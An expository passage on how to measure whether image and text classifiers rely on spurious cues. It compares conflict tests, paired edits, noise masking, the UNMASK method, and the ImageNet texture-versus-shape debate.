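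*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any cell of the grid, and it can reveal changes that the average hides. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Training to the end raised the average by 3.5 percentage points and worst-group accuracy by 53.3. However, worst-group accuracy doesn't show which wrong label the network chose, and the worst cell may not be a conflict cell. It also tends to be too low when cells are small, because taking the minimum favours cells that scored low by chance.

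The *mean log-odds* measures how strongly the network favours one feature's label over the other's. It is the average of log(P(*y*)/P(*t*)) over the inputs in each conflict cell, then across the cells, where *y* is the label the core feature supports, *t* is the label the cue supports, and P is the network's probability for a label. With two labels, this is the average margin. It still changes when accuracy is stuck at 0% or 100%, and a constant preference for one label cancels out because it raises the log-odds in one conflict cell and lowers them equally in the other.

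That cancellation can also be misleading, because a network that always gives the same answer has mean log-odds near zero, a conflict accuracy of 50% and a cue-choice rate of 50%, and so does a network that relies equally on two learned features. The two can be distinguished by their results in each cell. The mean can also depend heavily on a few very confident answers, and with more than two labels it leaves out the probability the network gives to labels other than the two being compared.

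Readers also need to know which cells a score covers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends labelling the same test inputs once by each cue and comparing the network's accuracy under the two sets of labels. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this over the whole grid, including the cells where the cues agree. They trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted one of three labels perfectly. Two of the three kinds of network followed colour almost completely and scored about 33.3% for the other features. That score comes from the third of the grid where the other feature agrees with colour, although guessing would give the same result. In the other cells, a network that always follows colour scores zero for shape.

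### Errors that do not follow the cue

With two labels, every wrong answer to a conflict input is the label the cue points to, so it counts towards the cue-choice rate. This is true even for the bird classifier from the first section, which ignores the background and is right on 80% of pictures.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) measure reliance on the cue as the average of two rates over pairs of inputs. The first is how often the network gives different answers to two inputs with the same core feature but different cues. The second is how often it gives the same answer to two inputs with the same cue but different core features. They prove that this average equals the error rate on conflict inputs if the network correctly classifies every input where the cue and the label agree, and the labels are balanced both overall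 and among the conflict inputs.

Comparing pairs doesn't remove the effect of ordinary errors, though. If the bird classifier's mistakes are independent, each share is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the measure is 0.32 even when the background has no influence on the network. Li and colleagues also plot the error rate on agreeing inputs, which shows how far a network is from meeting the first condition.

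With more than two labels, a network can be wrong without choosing the cue's label. If its errors are unrelated to the cue and spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong labels, the expected cue-choice rate is (1 − conflict accuracy)/(*K* − 1). A higher rate suggests that the cue attracts answers. Real errors don't spread evenly, since a network confuses cats with dogs more often than with ships, but this should have little effect on the expected rate if the test pairs every object with every wrong cue equally often. The comparison requires both conflict accuracy and the cue-choice rate, so a report that gives only one is incomplete.

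### An experiment with textures on photographs

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable a cue was during training and reported both rates. They blended textures into CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind had its own texture. In training, an image carried its own label's texture with probability *p* and another label's texture otherwise. At *p* = 0.10 the texture carried no information about the label, and at *p* = 1 it predicted the label perfectly.

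The evaluation used four test sets. In the matched set, texture and object were paired as in training, and in the conflict set they always disagreed. The texture-suppressed set removed the texture. The object-suppressed set blurred and faded the photograph and mixed 10% of it with 90% texture, which left faint traces of the object.

In the first version of the experiment, Park and colleagues took seven fixed representations, six from existing image networks and one of raw pixels, and trained a probe on each to name the object. The table gives averages over the seven. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

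| *p* | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate | Neither | Texture choice if errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.049 | 0.382 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.720 | 0.552 | 0.099 | 0.349 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.309 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.061 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.855 | 0.031 | 0.098 |

At *p* = 0.10, the probes got 43% of the conflict images wrong (an accuracy of 0.569), but they chose the texture's label about as often as they would by chance. Someone who saw only that accuracy might blame the texture for errors that come from weak object recognition. As *p* rose, matched accuracy improved and conflict accuracy fell, so reliance on the texture raised the usual test score.

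The texture-choice rate also changed earlier than conflict accuracy. Between *p* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.50 it nearly quadrupled, while conflict accuracy fell by only 0.061. More than half of the rise in texture choices was matched by a fall in third answers. The texture seems to have switched the probes from one wrong answer to another on many images, which does not change conflict accuracy.

A classifier can have low conflict accuracy even when it has learned the core feature to some extent. At *p* = 1, the probes were right on 11.4% of conflict images but on 35.6% of images without the texture. They could recognize some of the objects, but followed the texture when it was present.

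The strength of the texture also affects the score. At *p* = 0.10, conflict accuracy was 0.704 with a fainter texture and 0.520 with a stronger one. The texture-choice rates were 0.033 and 0.056, close to the accidental rates of 0.033 and 0.053. The stronger texture apparently made the objects harder to see without drawing answers toward its own label. Overlaying a cue can damage the core feature, which is another reason to match difficulty.

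Park and colleagues considered whether training with an uninformative texture simply produced weaker classifiers. They compared two probes on the same network. One, trained at *p* = 0.50, had a matched accuracy of 0.894 and a conflict accuracy of 0.725. The other, trained on degraded images whose texture always matched the label, had accuracies of 0.891 and 0.037. Probes with almost equal matched accuracy can therefore behave very differently when the texture and label disagree. The comparison doesn't show that the two probes were equally good at recognizing objects, because the texture helped the second one reach its matched accuracy.

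In the second version of the experiment, Park and colleagues trained two kinds of image network from scratch on data in which the texture was uninformative. Conflict accuracy was 0.305 and the texture-choice rate was 0.068. They then fine-tuned the networks on data in which the texture was a strong cue. After one pass through those data, conflict accuracy was 0.047 and the texture-choice rate was 0.827. After 48 passes, the texture-choice rate was 1. A conflict score therefore describes a network at only one point in training, and a network can quickly come to rely on a cue that was uninformative in its earlier training. The textures were artificial and strong, so networks may not adopt subtler cues as quickly.

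### Which feature wins when both fit the labels

At *p* = 1, texture and object fit the training labels equally well, and a conflict test shows which one the classifier relies on. A 2026 study of text classifiers ran many such tests comparing 37 features, including language, the presence of code, first-person voice and lying. For example, it trained a classifier to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code of matched length. A classifier that answers X for the Spanish prose and Y for the English code has learned to classify by language.

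The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The study used each pair in both combinations (for example, Spanish with code in one contest and Spanish with prose in another), which made 1,326 contests. All the main experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The study either fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y, or left the model unchanged and trained a probe on its activations, averaged over the passage.

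The study scored each contest by *D*, the mean log-odds in the two conflict cells, which is positive if feature A wins and negative if feature B wins. It then gave every feature a strength *s* such that *D* ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B. To test these strengths, it fitted them without one pair and predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

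For probes, there is a simple reason why one number per feature works so well. Suppose feature A shifts the average activation by +**a** or −**a**, depending on its value, and feature B shifts it by +**b** or −**b**. The two training classes then lie at **a** + **b** and −(**a** + **b**), and a simple probe measures position along the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict input lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is

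(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

When the cue and the label disagree, the feature that moves the activations further determines the prediction. A feature's strength is the squared size of the movement it causes. Real activations fit this description only roughly, because the effects of different features don't add up perfectly.

The ratings for fine-tuning and for probes agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across features and a correlation of 0.52 between the outcomes for individual pairs. Features such as a single inserted word or a fixed closing sentence were often much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it but hardly affected the probe. Two classifiers built on the same language model and trained on the same passages can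 therefore learn different features.

Other details of training also affected which feature the model learned. The fine-tuned model learned mood when it had to tell confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, but confidence when it had to tell confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same answer. The study also added one conflict cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifiers then followed that feature in only 69% of cases in the other conflict cell, so success in one cell doesn't guarantee success in the other.

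These results need some caution because AI systems wrote the passages and ran most of the experiments, and the researcher in charge didn't review the code in detail and put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. But Park and colleagues also found that whether the cue or the core feature wins depends on the classifier. In a task with textured digits, they trained two small networks on data in which texture predicted the label perfectly, then fine-tuned them for one pass. One had a conflict accuracy of 0.032 and the other 0.480. A report that a cue beats a core feature therefore needs to say what kind of classifier was used and how it was trained. A result for a probe on a frozen network applies to the probe, not to the answers the network itself would give.

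### What a perfect conflict score can establish

Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network has perfect accuracy for a feature over the whole grid if and only if it always gives the label that feature supports. They infer that its prediction then rests "solely" on that feature, but the proof covers only which answers the network gives, not how it produces them.

The network from the previous section, with a core part of 4 and a cue part of 1.123, has a margin of 2.877 on conflict inputs. A second network has a core part of 2.877 and doesn't use the cue. Both have a conflict accuracy of 100%, a cue-choice rate of zero, a worst-group accuracy of 100% and mean log-odds of 2.877 in the conflict cells. We therefore can't distinguish the two networks with these four measures, even with unlimited test data.

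A perfect score shows that the core feature outweighs the cue on the kind of conflict inputs tested, which rules out a network that mainly follows the cue. It doesn't show that the cue has no influence, but comparing these results with the agreeing cells can reveal that influence. In the agreeing cells, the first network's log-odds are 5.123, while the second's are still 2.877. Half the difference between agreeing and conflict cells is 1.123 for the first network, exactly the size of its cue part, and zero for the second. With real data, this comparison works only if the core feature is equally clear in both sets of cells, because clearer objects in the agreeing cells would produce the same difference in a network that ignores the cue.

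## Editing or removing the cue in ordinary inputs

In a paired edit, researchers change only the cue in an input and record how the network's output changes. Because this compares each input with an edited copy of itself, the objects in the agreeing and conflict cells don't need to be equally clear.

Researchers can record whether the edit changed the predicted label, how far that label's probability moved, or how far the margin moved. The margin is usually the most informative because it can change even when the label stays the same and the probability hardly moves.

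### Swapping, neutralizing and deleting

*Swapping* replaces the cue with one that points to another label, for example a water background with a land one. *Neutralizing* replaces it with something that points to neither label, such as a street where both kinds of bird appear equally often. *Deleting* removes the cue and leaves a gap, which in an image is usually black or grey pixels because most image classifiers need a value for every pixel.

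Suppose a bird contributes 3 to the margin, and the background adds 1 if it fits the bird and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A street background carries no information about the bird and adds 0. A black background is also uninformative, but none of the training images had one, and it happens to shift the output towards "landbird" by 0.5.

| Input | Margin before | Change after swapping | Change after neutralizing | Change after deleting |
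|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Landbird on land | 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 2 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |

Swapping the cue has twice the effect of neutralizing it, for the same reason that flipping the cue in the small network had twice the effect of switching off its cue neurons. The effect of deleting the cue includes both the loss of the cue and the effect of the black pixels.

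The network relies on the background in every row, but no edit changes the label it predicts. The average change in each column is zero because the gains and losses cancel out. If the cue and the label agreed on nine inputs out of ten, the average for swapping would be −1.6, so the result also depends on the test data.

Averaging absolute changes prevents this cancellation, but it counts every side effect of the edit as reliance. Black pixels would produce an average absolute change of 0.5 even in a network that ignored backgrounds.

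Researchers can often do better by following the label that the original cue pointed to and measuring how much its lead over the other label changes. Neutralizing lowers that lead by 1 in all four rows. Deleting lowers it by 1.5 or 0.5, which averages to 1 because the push towards "landbird" cancels out between water and land backgrounds. This average can still hide reliance if the cue works in opposite directions on different inputs, so researchers should report the spread as well.

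Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues compared several such edits in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of two networks of the same type.

| Background at test time | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.2% |
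| From another picture of the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| From a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Always from one particular other class | 48.8% | 71.1% |

The first network lost about 32 points when a random background replaced the original. It lost 12 of those points even when the new background came from the same class, probably because of rough edges and other effects of cutting and pasting. That leaves about 20 points due to the change in what the background depicted.

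Learning backgrounds would not have helped the second network in training, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points, so the objects were still recognizable after the edits. Pasting may still have hurt the first network's accuracy, because only the second had trained on pasted objects. A difference in accuracy also measures only the net change, so pictures classified correctly only after the background changed offset some of those newly misclassified.

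### When an edit changes more than the cue

**The edit also changes the core feature.** Image generators are prone to this because they learn from data that contain the same correlations. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors rely on those correlations, so even a minor edit can change other things. An editor told to replace a lake with a forest might also make the bird look more like a landbird. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) penalizes the reverse problem, in which an edit meant to change the label also alters things correlated with the label.

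Xiao and colleagues avoided generated fill-ins for a similar reason. A generator might learn to fill a hole in a picture of a flower by putting an insect there.

One check is to have people label the edited inputs without telling them the original labels. Another is to run the same edits on a network trained without the correlation, as in the second column of the table. If that network's output changes a lot, the edit has probably changed something besides the cue.

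**Filling in the removed region makes the input unusual.** Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of ImageNet pictures. A standard network's answers drifted towards unrelated labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", and changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first. A test that blacks out a cue therefore needs to compare the effect with that of an equally large black patch elsewhere in the same picture, and with that of the same patch in pictures without the cue.

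Retraining the network on pictures with half the squares blacked out made the problem much smaller. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes an earlier argument that, without such retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because the inputs are strange or because they have lost useful information. But retraining produces a different network, so it doesn't show whether the original one still relies on the cue.

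Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so researchers can also leave out the patches that contain the cue. In the same experiments, the transformer usually kept its original answer even without large parts of the image.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that some networks tolerate grey patches unusually well because their training included them. Two networks could therefore respond differently to a grey patch covering the cue even if they rely on the cue equally.

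**The edit leaves part of the cue behind.** In tests on 1,000 pictures of birds, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that inpainting, which fills a gap with plausible content, removed substantially more information about the bird than blurring it or greying it out. *MUTANT* (2020) points out that the edge of a mask may also reveal the outline of the missing object. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained only on objects against black was right on about 23% of pictures with the object removed, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute the difference to the size of the removed area.

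Researchers can detect such leftovers by training a separate classifier to recover the cue from the edited inputs. If it succeeds, the edit was incomplete, and a small change in the network's output is weak evidence of how much the network relies on the cue. Using several kinds of fill-in also helps, since they are unlikely to share all the same faults.

Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and a rewrite by a language model can alter the length, tone and vocabulary along with the cue. To check for these side effects, researchers use a placebo edit. They have the same language model rewrite texts that never contained the cue, changing about as many words, and compare how the two kinds of edit affect the network's output.

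**The cue has no location.** Researchers can't cut out an author's style, the length of a text, or the signs of the hospital spread across the chest X-rays, so they have to transform the whole input, as in the tests that suppress shape or texture. This makes it harder to preserve the core feature. It is therefore especially important to train a classifier to detect what remains of the cue and to have people check that the core feature is still recognizable.

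### Noise on core and spurious regions

Editing a specific part of an image requires a map of where the cue is. Singla and Feizi built such maps for their Salient ImageNet dataset. They started with a network trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, because neurons in such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 labels, they selected the five neurons that contributed most to predicting that label.

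Crowd workers looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether the neuron responded to the object or to something else. They classed 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious. Each neuron's activations across a picture served as a mask, **m**, with values from 0 to 1. The dataset has masks for about 52,500 pictures.

The edited picture is

**x** + σ(**z** ⊙ **m**)

Here **x** is the original picture, **z** is random noise, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. *Core accuracy* is the accuracy with noise on the spurious regions, and *spurious accuracy* is the accuracy with noise on the core regions. A network that relies only on core features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

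Singla and Feizi added noise instead of blacking regions out because black regions would be unlike the training pictures, and because the content survives under noise if the mask is inaccurate. The edit therefore weakens the cue without deleting it, and the scores depend on the noise level σ. Without noise, one network recognized every picture of a triumphal arch or an ostrich. At σ = 2, its core accuracy was about 40% for triumphal arches and almost zero for ostriches. A score at one noise level would not show such differences, so a report should give the whole curve of accuracy against σ.

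For four standard networks, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise covered spurious or core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. But noise anywhere in the picture may disrupt these networks, which would produce the same result. For individual features, Singla and Feizi checked that the pattern remained when the average amount of noise was similar, but this rules out only differences in the amount of noise. Adding the same amount of noise to regions that are neither core nor spurious would help show which explanation is right.

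The two scores also come from different sets of pictures, so each should be compared with the accuracy on the same pictures without noise. The method isn't suited to cues such as gender, which a heat map can't locate.

### Changing backgrounds on a large scale

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 image networks on ImageNet objects with new backgrounds. Black, white and noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 points. The choice among the three made little difference, so the drop is less likely to be an artifact of one particular background.

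They then pasted objects onto real scenes, making about 954,000 pictures. They emptied the scenes by inpainting the original objects with hand-guided selection, because automatic inpainting often left traces of the object or implausible structures. They ranked each pairing of object and scene by the distance between the labels of the pasted object and the original one, using the last-layer weights of ten trained classifiers. Average accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 14.5 points from the closest pairings to the farthest. The measured effect of a swap therefore depends on which contrary cue the researchers choose.

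Bersch and colleagues checked whether faults in the pasting could explain the decline. They had set the position and size of the objects without regard to distance, and 18 properties of the pictures, such as the object's area and the complexity of its outline, barely varied with distance. Allowing for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the decline by about a third, to 9.9 points, and every network still showed a decline. On a separate sample, they also allowed for visible edges around the objects, which hardly changed the estimate. Some of the remaining decline could still come from visual mismatches between particular objects and scenes, such as in lighting.

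Accuracy usually fell with distance, but it rose for a minority of scenes. These were more often human surroundings, while accuracy mostly fell for nature scenes. The overall average combines these opposite effects, so it can understate how much individual backgrounds matter.

### UNMASK: finding and removing cues in text

All these image tests need people to identify or locate the cue. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search for cues and the edits in *UNMASK*. For their main experiment, they trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI. Each MultiNLI example is a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the model must judge how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

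**Finding candidates.** The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed superficial patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that each line of code matched the description of its pattern. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172 of the 625 candidates.

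Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, repeated the test on held-out examples, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. One measure of association was the odds ratio. The odds of "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation word as when it did not.

**Screening for sufficiency.** A correlation between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't show that the network uses the pattern. The next step was therefore to take inputs that contained the pattern but had a different correct label, and measure how often the network still gave the label associated with the pattern. The pattern passed if this happened significantly more often than when the pattern was absent. This tests whether the cue is enough to make the network give the wrong label more often, despite the evidence of the core feature.

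All ten patterns passed for both models, so the screen removed nothing. Inputs with a pattern may differ from the rest in other ways, so passing doesn't prove that the pattern itself attracted the answers.

**Testing necessity with edits.** GPT-4o rewrote inputs to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new text without knowing what the label was supposed to be. Rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback. For each accepted pair, Ravuru and Srivastava calculated

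Δp = p(*y* | edited input) − p(*y* | original input)

where *y* is the label associated with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change was statistically significant. This is a weak sense of "necessary", because the network may still give the same label without the cue.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp for BERT, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
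|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | Not detected |
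| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Not detected | Not detected |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence of this, but it is poor evidence because the average shift was almost as large as for negation words and there were only 27 pairs. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

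### How far to trust the edited texts

Both models received the same edited texts. The edits in the fourth row had almost no average effect on RoBERTa, so altered meaning or fluency is a less likely explanation for BERT's shift on those texts.

The other patterns are less certain. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from MultiNLI and found that five had not clearly kept their label. In some, "never" had become "rarely". If a network ignored the cue but its probability for the original label fell from 1 to 0 in that tenth of the pairs, its average Δp would be −10 points, larger in magnitude than several effects in the table. The five cases were borderline, so the real distortion is probably much smaller, but the effects would be worth recalculating using only pairs whose labels people had confirmed.

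When an input contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so Δp can include the effects of other cues. Edits can also be incomplete. In the paper's worked example, a hypothesis contains "no one knows", and the edited version contains "cannot". The code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list. If BERT responds to negation in general, such an edit understates its reliance.

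It can also be unclear whether a pattern is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot", along with any overlapping patterns, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect for any pattern. But insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

For film reviews, the method proposed words such as "excellent" and "stupid", which express the sentiment the network is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples had a significant effect on BERT, and the average change in probability was below one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result and treat it as a successful check. But probabilities change little when the network is nearly certain, so the margins would be needed to tell whether the words really had so little influence.

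The same edits can measure how much a model still relies on the cues after an attempt to remove that reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT on MultiNLI examples balanced for the patterns it used, then tested it again on the edited pairs. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the average size of Δp by 62%. Training the model alongside a simple classifier given only the cues reduced it by 52%, with large differences between runs.

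The second method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS, a test set designed to mislead networks that rely on shared words. Fine-tuning raised it to 56.8%. Results varied too much between runs to rank the methods reliably, but both left more than a third of the original effect on the edited pairs.

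## Why tests of texture reliance in ImageNet networks reached opposite answers

A conflict test reverses a cue and suppression weakens it, and the two can give opposite answers about the same network. This has happened with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns wherever they occur. Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether these networks, when trained on ImageNet, recognize objects mainly by texture, such as fur, or by shape. Two of the four main studies support texture, one supports shape, and in the fourth a standard network responded to both about equally. The same difficulties arise with any cue, although texture is not strictly a spurious one, because fur is part of what a cat looks like.

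### Images with one object's shape and another's texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested four convolutional networks on images with little texture. The networks were much less accurate than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on drawings that showed only edges. But the networks were trained on photographs, so they might have failed because these images looked unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

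They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until it resembles one picture in content and another in style. Content is a trained network's activations at each position in the image. Style is how strongly the responses of the network's different filters correlate across the whole image, regardless of position.

The researchers started with images of 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, three for each of 16 categories. Some textures were patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, the researchers used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks classified every object and texture image correctly. The researchers then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from their analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

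Their score, the *shape bias*, is

n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images that the network labels by shape and n_t is the number it labels by texture. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had a shape bias of 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Ten people, who saw each image only briefly, had a shape bias of 95.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks classify by local texture instead of global shape. Training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, so the preference was not built into the architecture.

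The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) repeated the test with a ResNet-50, whose answers matched the shape for 11.7% of the images, the texture for 48.4% and neither for 39.9%. Its shape bias of 19.5% is therefore calculated from only the 60.1% of answers that matched either cue.

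Changes in the ratio can mislead too. Hermann and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on images sometimes passed through an edge-detecting filter, and its shape bias was 24.8%. Most of the apparent gain in shape bias came from a drop in texture choices to 38.9%, because the network chose the shape only slightly more often, for 12.8% of the images. Combining colour distortion, blur, noise, gentler cropping and longer training had a larger effect, with 38.3% shape choices and 23.3% texture choices, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

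### Three objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment favoured texture for the networks and shape for the people. The textures also carried colour and local shape (contours and parts of silhouettes), so a network that followed the "texture" might have been responding to colour or local shape. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background. Because a convolutional network pools evidence from all positions, the texture could influence the answer from more of the image than the shape could. The people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which might have drawn their attention to shape.

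The objection about icons can explain only the human results. The objection about colour and local shape depends partly on definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they accept that it can contain small shapes. A row of bottles is therefore a texture, even though each bottle has a recognizable outline.

The objection about backgrounds is easier to test, and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) had already tested it in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They gradually faded the textured background of the same images to white. Then they gave a network three images at a time and checked whether its activations for one were closer to those for the image with the same shape or the image with the same texture.

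With the full background, the activations of a standard ResNet-50 were closer to the shape match in only 2% of trials. With a white background, this rose to slightly over half. Two vision transformers reached between 70% and 80%. Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they applied the original classification procedure to networks trained on labelled images, so the background contributed to the measured preference for texture.

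A white background also skews the test, because it removes some of the texture and makes the outline clearer. Even an untrained ResNet-50 favoured shape in the comparison of activations, so a score above half doesn't show that a network has learned to recognize objects by shape.

### Suppressing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories, rather than putting cues in conflict. They suppressed global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, suppressed local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images using written category names instead of icons.

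The table shows the accuracy that people and some of the networks kept, as a share of their accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
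| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when images were cut into small pieces. Suppressing texture still reduced its accuracy slightly more than suppressing global shape did, which fits the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that global shape matters less to these networks than local information. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call that local information texture or shape.

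Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial and satellite images serve as a positive control, showing that the filter can reveal reliance on texture. These networks lost substantial accuracy when the researchers applied it, as one would expect for categories such as fields and residential areas.

The shuffling is more doubtful because it creates artificial edges between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues checked the effect of these edges by drawing the grid from a shuffled image over the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on images with only the lines and 0.07 on shuffled images, so the lines caused about half of the drop in score. Not all of that half is an artefact, because the lines also interrupt some real contours, but the 28% in the table probably overstates how much the network relies on local shape.

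The choice of photographs also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues mostly used those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such easy pictures may remain recognizable without their texture. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy under texture suppression and 24% under local shape suppression. Suppressing local shape still reduced accuracy more, and did so in 88% of the classes, but the loss from suppressing texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected photographs.

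### How one network can prefer texture and rely on shape

A conflict test measures *preference*, meaning which feature determines the network's answer when two features point to different classes. Suppression measures *reliance*, meaning how much worse the network does on ordinary inputs when one of those features is removed. A network's answers can follow one feature in a conflict test even though removing the other hurts its performance more.

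Suppose shape adds 3 to the margin on every photograph. Texture adds 5 on 70% of the photographs but subtracts 1 on the other 30%, perhaps because the animal is wet or the light is unusual. The margin is then either 8 or 2, so the network is always right.

In a conflict image with a clear texture, the texture contributes 5 to one label and the shape contributes 3 to another, so the network chooses the texture's label. Removing texture from the ordinary photographs leaves a margin of 3 on all of them, and accuracy stays at 100%. Removing shape leaves a margin of 5 or −1, and accuracy falls to 70%. The network therefore chooses texture over shape when the two conflict, but relies more on shape in ordinary photographs, at least as measured by accuracy.

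Something similar could have happened with ImageNet networks, because Geirhos and colleagues used only textures that all four networks recognized. Their conflict images therefore contained few of the weak or misleading textures found in ordinary photographs. ImageNet networks can strongly prefer texture in that test and still lose only a modest amount of accuracy when texture is filtered out, as Burgert and colleagues did.

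### New images and a new score

Kim and colleagues still compared shape with texture but replaced the images and the score. They first asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in the original conflict images. People identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42%. In some images, though, the texture was easier to identify than the shape. For example, a keyboard with elephant skin was hard to recognize as a keyboard.

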